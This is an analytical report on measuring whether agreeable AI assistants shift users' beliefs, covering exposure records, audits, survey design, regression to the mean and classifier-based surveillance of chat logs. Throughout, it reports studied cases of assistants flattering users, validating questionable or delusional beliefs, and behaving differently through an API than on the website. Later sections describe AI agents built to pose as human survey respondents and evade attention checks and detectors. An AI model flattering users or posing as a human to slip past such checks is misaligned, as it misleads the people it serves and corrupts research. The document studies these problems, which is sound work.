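In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, adding a user profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the rate ranged from under 0.2% in one model to 48% in another. Across the models, it was 34% when users signaled little openness to disagreement and 14% when they welcomed it. The users were invented and the messages were designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in everyday use.

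The dose of agreement varies by topic within a single product, so a single score for Claude would be wrong for most topics. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and examined those in which people wanted personal guidance. Its automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to the extract that Willison (2026) quotes.

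It would also soon be out of date. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A person who talked about their marriage every week could therefore receive half the dose after the update, even if they used the assistant in the same way. So a usable exposure record needs the date, model version, topic and whether memory was on, as well as the number of conversations.

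### Surveys, logs, donated histories and audits

No single instrument supplies all of this.

| Instrument | Conversations on the belief | Excess agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | From memory | No | People misjudge their own use |
| Browser and app logs | Total use, usually not topic | No | Other devices are missing |
| Donated chat histories | Yes | Yes, if researchers grade the replies | Few donors, mostly heavy users |
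| Audits with standard prompts | No | Yes, for a standard user | Results depend on version and interface |

Surveys cost little and reach people who don't use AI, but the answers are inaccurate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On five of the tasks, almost nobody expected to use it, yet 21% to 54% of people did.

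People also often misjudge what they use AI assistants for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared what 52 people said about their use with their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages. The comparison covered eight kinds of personal request, such as asking the assistant to make a decision or to lay out the options. Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named the kind they made most often. Random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers.

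People overestimated how often they asked for help with their own thinking and underestimated how often they asked to be told what to think or do. Some of the mismatch may come from errors by the language model that sorted the messages, since its labels matched those of human annotators a little under three quarters of the time. Still, 92% of the participants accepted its report of their use as accurate.

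Browser logs don't rely on people remembering what they did. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses desktop browsing records that Comscore, a market research firm, collects from a panel of 45,386 American households. Certain web requests show when someone had a conversation with ChatGPT and whether they were signed in. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) points out that such records also show what else people read, which is mostly missing from AI companies' own logs. But the records cover a household's activity on one computer, so they miss phone use and may mix the browsing of different household members. They also contain only web addresses, not what anyone asked or how the assistant replied.

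The companies' logs contain the text, but they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

Donated chat histories come closest to the data the formula requires. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their ChatGPT conversations, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected these copies from 300 users. The files contain both sides of each conversation and record when each message was sent and which model replied. A researcher could count the conversations about immigration, grade the replies for agreement and match each reply to a model version.

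Donors are unusual, though. That project required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Of the 932 people who began the survey by Cheng and colleagues, 139 met the requirements and 52 finished. The number of messages each donor sent also roughly doubled every year, so a dose recorded at the start of a three-year cohort study would be badly out of date by the end.

None of the four instruments measures how much weight a user gives the assistant. Researchers can estimate the average weight by randomly varying the advice and measuring how far people's views shift. A person's chat history offers at best a proxy for their individual weight, such as how often they ask the assistant to decide for them.

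### The audit of chat and programming interfaces

An audit estimates excess agreement by sending the same messages to each model. Researchers usually do this through a programming interface (API), which lets software query a model automatically, but most people use a website or an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the API gives the same results as the website or app.

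The study used 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience. Each message started four conversations, one with ChatGPT-4o and one with ChatGPT-5 on the website, and the same two through the API, for a total of 56. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. On the website, research assistants copied every message by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviors, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

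ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT-5, and the website version behaved somewhat worse than the API version. OpenAI's documentation had presented both API versions as suitable for evaluating the models in its chat product.

This is a problem for studies that use benchmark scores as exposure data. ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior as ChatGPT-5 on the website, but the API results imply a ratio of about six or more. A cohort study that assigned API scores to users would exaggerate the difference in dose between the two groups and so underestimate the effect of each unit of dose. No single correction factor would fix this, because the API scores were too high for ChatGPT-4o and too low for ChatGPT-5.

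Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with an earlier benchmark's August results for the same prompts. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior. By October that ratio had roughly reversed, although the endpoint's name had not changed. An undated score is therefore nearly useless for measuring exposure.

The audit was small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (their overall scores correlated at 0.52). Its topics were far from ordinary politics, and it used temporary chats, which excluded any effect of memory. The size of the gap may well differ for a question about immigration, but researchers can't assume there is no gap.

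The choice of test adds another source of error. Naveed and Fain gave one model both mild and strong instructions to be sycophantic. Both versions validated users in 94% of replies, but the strong version accepted users' assumptions 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the mild one. A researcher who measured only validation would have assigned both versions the same dose. For a study of beliefs, how often the model accepts users' assumptions probably matters more than how often it validates them.

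### What measurement error does to the result

Errors in the dose make a real effect look smaller. Epidemiologists call this regression dilution, and for random errors the formula is simple:

observed slope = reliability × true slope

The slope is the change in belief for each unit of dose. Reliability is the share of the variation in the recorded dose that reflects real differences between people:

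reliability = variance of true dose ÷ (variance of true dose + variance of error)

Suppose, for simplicity, that dose is the number of conversations about immigration, and that every ten conversations harden a person's view by 0.05 SD. If self-reports have a reliability of 0.4, people who report ten more conversations than average really had only about four more, because many of them overreported. Their views are therefore only 0.02 SD harder, so the study finds a slope of 0.02 SD per ten reported conversations instead of 0.05. It also needs about two and a half times as many people to detect the effect as it would with a perfect measure. The 0.4 is illustrative, since nobody has published a reliability for this kind of dose.

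Researchers can estimate the reliability of survey answers by collecting chat histories from a subsample and comparing them with the same people's answers. Dividing the observed slope of 0.02 by a reliability of 0.4 gives the true slope, 0.05, but also multiplies the margin of error by 2.5. Parikh and colleagues recommend this kind of calibration and suggest passive smartphone recording as one way to check what people report.

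Giving every user of a model that model's average score creates a different kind of error. Individual users differ from the average, which makes the estimated slope less precise but, in a linear analysis, does not shrink it. This holds only if the score is the true average for those users, and scores measured through the API may not match that average.

The correction for dilution also fails when the errors are not random. If everyone reported 30% fewer conversations than they had, the slope per reported conversation would be too large. The problem is worse when the errors depend on the belief itself. Someone whose views on immigration have hardened may remember more of the conversations about it, and the data would then show a dose-response relationship even if the assistant had changed nobody's mind.

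## Measuring beliefs and the smallest shift a survey can detect

Even if researchers know each person's exact dose of agreement, they need a measure of belief that is sensitive to its effect. The population's average answer, which pollsters report most often, is a bad choice because an assistant that sides with everyone pushes the two camps in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel out in the average.

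### How a population divides around a fixed average

Suppose views on immigration follow a standard normal curve, which has an average of 0 and an SD of 1, and agreement moves everyone 0.034 SD away from the middle. On the 0-to-100 scale with an SD of 25, each person moves 0.85 points. The average stays at 0, but the variance, which is the square of the SD, grows:

new variance = 1 + (2 × 0.034 × 0.798) + 0.034² ≈ 1.055

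Here 0.798 is the average distance from the mean of a standard normal distribution. The new SD is the square root of 1.055, or 1.027, so the spread has grown by about 2.7%.

The shifts cancel exactly only when the two sides are equally large. If 60% of people lean one way, the average moves toward the majority by 0.007 SD, a fifth of the distance each person moved.

The figure of 0.034 SD is the shift measured in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a trial in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views for eight weeks. Arguing with users is the reverse of sycophancy, so the figure is a benchmark for a small but plausible effect, not an estimate of what agreement does. The benchmark is loose because its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.069.

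### The smallest difference between two polls

Knowing how small a change a poll can detect helps in choosing an outcome. The simple case to start with is one in which everyone moves in the same direction, so the average changes.

The standard error of a poll's average is the typical size of its chance error. In SD units, it is √(design effect / n), where n is the number of people interviewed. The design effect measures the precision lost through weighting, which pollsters use to make a sample match the population. With a design effect of 1.5, 2,500 interviews give the same precision as about 1,670 from a simple random sample.

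A comparison of two independent polls contains the chance errors of both, so its standard error is √(2 × design effect / n). By convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 × design effect / n)

With 2,500 people per poll and a design effect of 1.5, the smallest detectable shift is about 0.10 SD, nearly three times the benchmark of 0.034 SD. Detecting a shift the size of the benchmark takes about 20,000 people in each poll.

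The number of people each poll needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If only half the population is exposed, the average moves by 0.017 SD and each poll needs about 81,000 people. If exposure is 13%, which is the share of British voters who had used a chatbot for election information in 2024, each poll needs 1.2 million.

Real polls are far smaller. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, describe a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which implies a design effect of about 1.4. Two such surveys could detect a shift as small as about 0.065 SD. KFF (2026), a health research organization, interviewed 2,480 adults for a May 2026 poll. Good Morning America (2026) reports that poll's margin of error as 2.7 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9. With two such polls, the minimum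 detectable effect is 0.11 SD.

### Comparing the outcomes

If agreement pushes people outward, researchers have to measure something other than the average. The table shows how pushing everyone outward by 0.034 SD would change four measures of position, and how many people each of two independent polls would need to include to detect the change. The design effect is again 1.5.

| Outcome | Change | People per poll |
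|---|---|---|
| Average | None | No number is enough |
| SD | Grows by 2.7% | 16,000 |
| Share more than 2 SD from the middle | Rises from 4.55% to 4.93% | 74,000 |
| Gap between two parties 1 SD apart | Grows by 0.03 SD | 80,000 |

The SD does best because everyone's answer contributes to it, while the share at the extremes depends on a few people. KFF classed 1% of its 2,480 respondents, or about 25 people, as consistent believers based on their answers to four false claims about vaccines. If that group grew by an eighth, the next poll of the same size would include about three more consistent believers.

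The gap between parties is the most familiar measure of polarization, but it understates the effect of an agreeable assistant because some members of each party are on the other party's side of an issue. If the average Democrat and the average Republican are 1 SD apart on immigration, about 28% of each party's members are on the other party's side of the midpoint. The assistant pushes those members away from their own party's position, which offsets much of its effect on the rest. The party averages separate by only 0.03 SD, although the assistant has moved people on opposite sides of the issue 0.068 SD further apart.

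Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem by sorting participants by the leaning they stated before each decision. Among people who did not chat, that leaning significantly predicted the choice in 29 of the 30 decisions. A pollster who interviews each person only once has no earlier answer to sort by. Sorting people by their current answer would be circular, because anyone the assistant had moved across the midpoint would end up in the wrong group.

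The SD has weaknesses too. A person who already answers 100 on a 100-point scale can't move outward, so the SD will miss some divergence when many people answer at the ends of the scale. Careless answers also increase the SD. The questions need enough response options to register a small move. Splitting normally distributed answers into yes or no at the midpoint loses over a third of the information about the average and nearly all the information about the spread. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the effect on a three-question index was nearly two standard errors from zero. When they recoded one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was about 1 percentage point with a standard error of 1.36.

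Measuring certainty avoids the cancellation problem, because agreement should make both sides surer of themselves. Average certainty can therefore rise while the average position stays the same. The ordinary formula applies, so detecting a rise of 0.034 SD takes about 20,000 people per poll. KFF's polls show how a summary of positions can hide a change in certainty. In both January and May 2026, 81% of American adults were confident that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is safe for children, but the share who were "very confident" rose from 48% to 53%. That 5-point rise is close to the smallest change that polls of this size can distinguish from chance, and no evidence connects it to chatbots.

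Affective polarization is a less direct outcome. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate their feelings toward each party from 0 to 100 and subtracting one rating from the other. If an assistant praises a woman's reasoning about immigration, there is no obvious reason she would come to dislike people who disagree, unless the assistant also disparages them. The effect on dislike is therefore probably smaller than the effect on certainty, and an election campaign can easily obscure it. It's still worth measuring, because two camps could converge on policy without liking each other any better.

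### Interviewing the same people again

Most of the variation in a poll consists of lasting differences between people. Someone near 90 on the immigration scale in January will probably be near 90 in December. Two separate polls draw different people, and this variation becomes noise in the comparison. Interviewing the same people twice removes much of it:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 × design effect × (1 − r) / n)

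Here r is the test-retest correlation, which measures how closely people's second answers follow their first. If r is 0.8, the number of people needed falls to a fifth, so about 4,100 people interviewed twice are enough to detect an average shift of 0.034 SD. Detecting the 2.7% growth in spread takes about 5,800 people interviewed twice, instead of 16,000 in each poll.

A change over time could have many causes, though, so researchers who want to know about assistants have to compare exposed people with unexposed ones. If the two groups are equal in size and the analysis adjusts for everyone's first answer, the formula becomes:

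minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(4 × design effect × (1 − r²) / total n)

| Design | Share exposed | People needed to detect 0.034 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate polls | Everyone | 20,000 in each |
| Two separate polls | Half | 81,000 in each |
| Same people twice, change over time | Everyone | 4,100 |
| Same people twice, exposed against unexposed | Half | 14,600 |

The last row is the realistic one. It calls for about 29,000 interviews, compared with 163,000 for the separate polls.

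The trial by Velez and colleagues shows this gain in practice. At the end, 1,154 people with the arguing chatbot and 1,412 without it answered the survey. Those sample sizes alone would give a standard error of about 0.040 SD, but they reported 0.018 SD. Using the information they already had about each participant therefore improved precision as much as surveying nearly five times as many people. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) shows that several design practices reinforce each other, and that combining at least two can make such experiments much cheaper.

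One objection to asking people the same question twice is that they may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2020) tested this across six studies and found little or no bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran six classic experiments with 13,163 people and, as the title indicates, recommend repeated measures for most such experiments. Both papers concern survey experiments, which are much shorter than cohort studies. Over a year or more, a larger worry is that people drop out and that those who leave differ from those who stay.

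### Regression to the mean

With two answers from each person, researchers can also keep shifts in opposite directions from canceling out. They can record which side of the middle each person started on, count movement away from the middle as positive and movement toward it as negative, and average the results.

Unfortunately, this measure goes wrong even when nothing has happened. Some of the people who give an extreme answer in January hold extreme views, and others had just watched an infuriating news report or clicked carelessly. By December the second group has mostly drifted back. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. With a test-retest correlation of 0.8, people who were 2 SD from the average in January will be only 1.6 SD from it in December, on average. Across the whole population the apparent movement is:

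(1 − 0.8) × 0.798 ≈ 0.16 SD toward the middle

People seem to have moderated by almost five times the benchmark, even though nothing caused a shift. If an assistant had made everyone's views more extreme by 0.034 SD, the data would still show moderation of about 0.13 SD. A company that surveyed its users before and after a year of chatting could publish this apparent moderation as proof that its product makes people's views less extreme.

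A control group corrects for regression to the mean, because people who didn't use the assistant regress too. If they appear to moderate by 0.16 SD and users by only 0.126 SD, the assistant left users 0.034 SD more extreme than they would otherwise have been. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment used a no-chat group as its control, and without it their finding of convergence would be hard to believe.

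But the subtraction works only if answers are equally stable in both groups. Random assignment ensures this, but people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics, and their opinions may be more stable. Suppose their test-retest correlation is 0.84 and that of non-users is 0.80. Even if the assistant changed nobody's mind, users will appear to moderate by 0.13 SD and non-users by 0.16 SD. The difference is 0.032 SD, nearly as large as the benchmark.

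A second interview before the exposure begins would help. Researchers could use the first interview to decide which side each person is on, and measure change from the second to the third. If the instability is noise in people's answers, most of the regression to the mean happens between the first two interviews, so it doesn't distort the measured change. Researchers could also check whether the two groups' answers were equally stable before the exposure.

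### Changes in the questions and the people

A shift of 0.034 SD moves the result of an evenly split yes-or-no question by about 1.4 percentage points. Changes in how pollsters ask a question, or whom they ask, can easily move the result by as much.

KFF's surveys include an example of changed wording. The share of adults recorded as never using social media for health information fell from 45% in July 2025 to 39% in May 2026, but in 2025 KFF had asked only social media users and counted everyone else as "never". The drop of 6 points is equivalent to about 0.15 SD. If the change in the question accounts for even a quarter of it, the distortion is as large as the benchmark. The only safe course is to keep the wording fixed or, if it has to change, to ask random halves of one sample the old and new versions and subtract the difference.

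The source of respondents can change as well. According to SSRS (2026), the firm that did the interviewing, 1,019 of the 1,343 people in KFF's poll of February and March 2026 came from the firm's own standing panel of survey respondents. In May KFF used fresh samples of home addresses and prepaid phone numbers. How much such a switch matters depends on simple arithmetic:

false shift = change in a group's share of the sample × difference between groups

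If Republicans and Democrats are on average 1 SD apart on immigration, and the new sample has 3.4 percentage points more Republicans and 3.4 points fewer Democrats, the overall average moves by 0.034 SD.

Weighting corrects most imbalances of this kind. KFF weights by recalled vote, education and frequency of internet use, among other things, but not by AI use, so a sample can have the right mix of voters and still contain too many heavy chatbot users. Nonresponse is high enough to allow this. In Pew's panel, 87% of the people invited to the February 2026 survey answered it, but the cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who declined to join the panel or left it, was 3%. A constant imbalance cancels when researchers compare two waves, but a panel that gradually loses people who dislike technology would produce a false trend.

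### Survey answers written by AI

AI can also change a survey's results by answering the questions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to catch careless respondents. It also declined to recite the Constitution, which a language model can do but hardly any person can.

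Westwood then looked at seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents per poll would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Similarly, if fake respondents differ from real ones by 1 SD on average, they would produce the benchmark belief shift of 0.034 SD by making up just 3.4% of the sample, or 54 people in a poll of that size.

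Researchers disagree about whether real surveys contain that many. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first ran their detection tests on 211 people whom they watched in person, and 2.4% failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% (Prolific) to 41% (a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk). Respondents who failed were much more accepting of using AI to complete surveys, and their answers accounted for most of the difference between the Mechanical Turk sample and the verified humans.

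A study funded by Prolific had more reassuring results. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood withheld the agent's code. They also argue that an agent that can pass one survey would still have to keep up a believable identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

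The two prevalence studies disagree less than they appear to. The rate Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific was not significantly higher than the rate among people they had watched, and their tests may also flag people who paste in text or look up answers. Both studies found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst. Some researchers think dishonest humans remain the larger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes evidence that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English, filling in surveys for money.

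The present rate is a poor guide to next year's. Zhang and colleagues commissioned an agent from a designer who knew all their tests, and it evaded detection every time, but it cost $6.23 per survey to earn a payment of $1. Cost is becoming a weaker deterrent. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran three freely available agents on a single computer at no cost beyond electricity. Every agent they tested still failed at least one check, and written answers were the clearest sign of an agent. But text detectors aren't enough on their own. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that the performance of existing detectors fell toward chance when agents imitated a whole person.

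For research on divergence, the distribution of AI answers matters most. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, warn that AI answers vary less than human ones. Suppose a population's spread has grown by 2.7%, and that fake respondents all answer near the average. If they make up about 5% of the second poll and none of the first, the measured spread will not change. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, suggest treating such convergence as a warning that AI agents are entering a survey. But Conlon and Schwardmann also found convergence among real people who talked to an assistant, so a fall in spread could mean either that assistants are making people's views more alike or that AI agents are answering the survey.

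Other contamination would produce false divergence. An agent told to favor one party can report extreme ratings of both parties while keeping its invented party membership. Careless human respondents can inflate estimates of rare beliefs. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on polling, Courtney Kennedy explains that respondents who rush through surveys for the money tend to answer "yes". If 2% of a sample agrees with everything, a belief that 2.28% of people hold will appear to have 4.2% support. The benchmark push would raise true support only from 2.28% to 2.47%.

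These errors would matter less if they were constant, but people may well use AI more to answer surveys as they use it more for everything else. The measured distribution would then change just as exposure rose. Even within one survey, the heaviest users of assistants are probably the most likely to let one write their answers, so contamination could differ between the groups researchers want to compare.

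The best available protection against fake respondents is to choose people for the survey instead of letting them volunteer. Pew draws its panel from a list of home addresses, and nobody can sign up or hold several accounts. Members take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so Kennedy estimates that a cheat could earn $22 a month, compared with a hypothetical $30,000 from five fake accounts on sites that anyone can join. A member can still ask a chatbot for help, but one person in a panel of thousands has little effect on the result. However, recruiting 14,600 people by post costs far more than recruiting the same number of volunteers online.

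## Surveillance through conversation logs and repeated polls

A health agency tracks measles by counting cases the same way every week. Tracking belief drift this way requires five things. The case definition states what counts as a case. The denominator is the group the cases come from, such as all conversations or all users. The instrument, a classifier or survey question, must give the same reading when nothing has changed. The baseline is the level before the suspected cause arrived. The alarm rule, fixed in advance, sets how far a reading must depart from the baseline to trigger an investigation.

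Surveillance is of little use without a stable instrument. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) gives the example of early cholesterol tests, which were too inaccurate to compare populations until a CDC program gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. Research on sycophancy does not have one yet.

### Anthropic's count of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closest to a surveillance system for AI conversations. They analyzed 1,499,397 randomly sampled Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Of the three, the potential for false beliefs, which they call "reality distortion potential", is most similar to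 belief drift.

To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as plain coding help, which left 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates for reality distortion potential:

| Level | What the assistant does | Share of conversations |
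|---|---|---|
| Mild | Is sycophantic or lets a minor factual error pass | 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief or gives biased information | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or makes information up | 1 in 1,300 |

About 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort their actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it most often did so by validating what they already believed, and rarely by inventing facts.

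The study's great strength is its size. The severe rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, so the sampling error is about 3% of the rate. If Anthropic repeated the count in another week, it could detect a change of about 12%, such as a rise from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 1,160.

For a whole population, though, the mild cases may matter more. They are over twenty times as common as the severe ones, and by Rose's argument, a weak influence on many people can have a larger total effect than a strong influence on a few. The study is also most likely to miss these cases, because its screening model discarded them more often than serious ones.

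### Conversations, people and beliefs

A severe case is a conversation that could have distorted someone's beliefs, but the user may have ignored the reply or already believed in the conspiracy for years. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user writing "you've opened my eyes" or acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an underestimate, since people often don't tell a chatbot what they went on to think or do. But it could also overstate how often beliefs changed, because the transcripts don't record what people believed beforehand.

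The choice of denominator can also make the same problem look more or less common. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that small differences in measurement can substantially change the reported numbers for such rare events.

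A study of beliefs needs to count people, but Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so their data can't show how severe cases are distributed among users. If the cases fell at random, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would have a better than even chance of at least one. If they cluster among a few users in crisis, most heavy users would never have one.

Anthropic's later study of personal guidance did filter its million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. But comparing its 9% sycophancy rate with the 1 in 60 from December wouldn't reveal a trend, because the case definition and the denominator both changed. According to the extract that Willison quotes, the later study's classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The 9% rate applies only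 to requests for guidance.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier can miss real cases and flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

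true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In their example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test's estimated sensitivity was 94.1% and its estimated specificity was 96.9%. The corrected rate is 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. But the standard error of the corrected rate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the rate itself, mainly because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 uninfected people.

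The correction can also raise a rate. In *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems*, it raises the estimated prevalence of a tapeworm in Poland from 16.5% to 18.6%. When a condition is common, missed cases can outweigh false alarms. When it is rare, even a tiny false alarm rate applies to a huge number of harmless cases. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for how many flagged cases are real:

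share of flagged cases that are real = sensitivity × true rate ÷ flagged rate

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is severe, and a classifier detects every severe conversation and has a specificity of 99.9%. It will also flag about 1 in 1,000 of the harmless conversations, so only about half of the conversations it flags will be severe.

The next table applies the correction to Anthropic's severe rate. The specificity is for the whole process, including screening. The assumed sensitivity is 88% because, in a test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

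| Assumed specificity | False cases | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,160 |
| 99.98% | 300 | 1 in 1,570 |
| 99.96% | 600 | 1 in 2,440 |
| 99.9% | 1,500 | Below zero |

The last row is impossible because the process flagged only about 1,140 conversations, so the true specificity must be above 99.9%. Edwards and colleagues advise discarding such incompatible values. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) instead sets negative rates to zero. Here, that would turn a wrong guess about the classifier into a finding that severe cases don't exist. Negative rates can also result from estimating specificity with too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalog fell below zero because the estimate relied on only three labels.

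The process could reach such a high specificity because screening removed 93% of conversations before detailed grading. But if Opus 4.5 wrongly graded 1 in 200 of the remaining conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 550 cases, nearly half the total.

The validation was too small to show that false alarms are rare. A human labeler graded 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Even if it had graded 50 harmless conversations without an error, its false alarm rate could still be nearly 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 200 would take about 600 harmless conversations without an error. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

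A constant false alarm rate would distort a trend less, because it raises every reading by about the same amount. However, a classifier's errors may depend on which model it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both models could produce a confident estimate that the less accurate model scored higher.

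Anthropic would risk the same bias if it tracked sycophancy across several versions of Claude using one set of human labels. Labeling each version separately avoids that bias but may leave too much uncertainty. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two groups separately, the interval for their difference ran from −0.15 to 0.20, so even the direction of the difference was unclear.

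### The rise in user feedback

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't measure an earlier baseline in the same kind of data. The company keeps conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer, so they classified 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

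The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to those models. The rate rose over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Risky topics also became more common, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more comfortable discussing their vulnerabilities, or a different group of people may have started rating conversations.

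The rate of potentially disempowering conversations could increase just because people rate different kinds of conversations. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, 40 are complaints about faulty code and 4 are potentially disempowering. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 4 are now among 80 rated conversations, and the rate rises from 4% to 5%. The feedback data are consistent with this explanation, since software's share of the rated conversations fell while the share of ratings that were positive rose from 76% to 84%. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined across model generations, which makes it less likely that the increase came from Claude becoming more agreeable.

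### Polls that repeat the same questions

Polls measure beliefs directly and include people who don't use AI. Since 2023, KFF has asked American adults whether they have heard certain false health claims and whether they think the claims are true. The table shows the first and latest results for four of these claims, from KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026). The last column combines "definitely true" and "probably true".

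| False claim | Period | Had heard it | Thought it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism | June 2023 to May 2026 | 65% to 66% | 24% to 26% |
| The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | March 2024 to May 2026 | 18% to 29% | 19% to 17% |
| COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | June 2023 to May 2026 | 41% to 46% | 20% to 27% |
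| mRNA vaccines can change your DNA | April 2025 to May 2026 | 45% to 36% | 30% to 24% |

The share who had heard that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles rose from 18% to 33% in the first year, then fell to 29%. Belief in the claim barely changed, but the share calling it "definitely false" rose from 38% to 44%. How many people have heard a claim depends partly on news coverage, according to KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard*, so these questions measure exposure from any source, not just AI.

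Belief that the COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus rose by 7 points, more than chance would explain. Six of those points came between June 2023 and January 2025, a period that included a presidential election and rapid growth in chatbot use. The polls can't separate these influences. KFF also found that people who often used AI or social media for health information were more likely to believe several of the claims, but this doesn't show whether the use or the belief came first.

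The KFF series also lacks a baseline from before chatbots, because its first readings came seven months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

### Polarization was rising before chatbots

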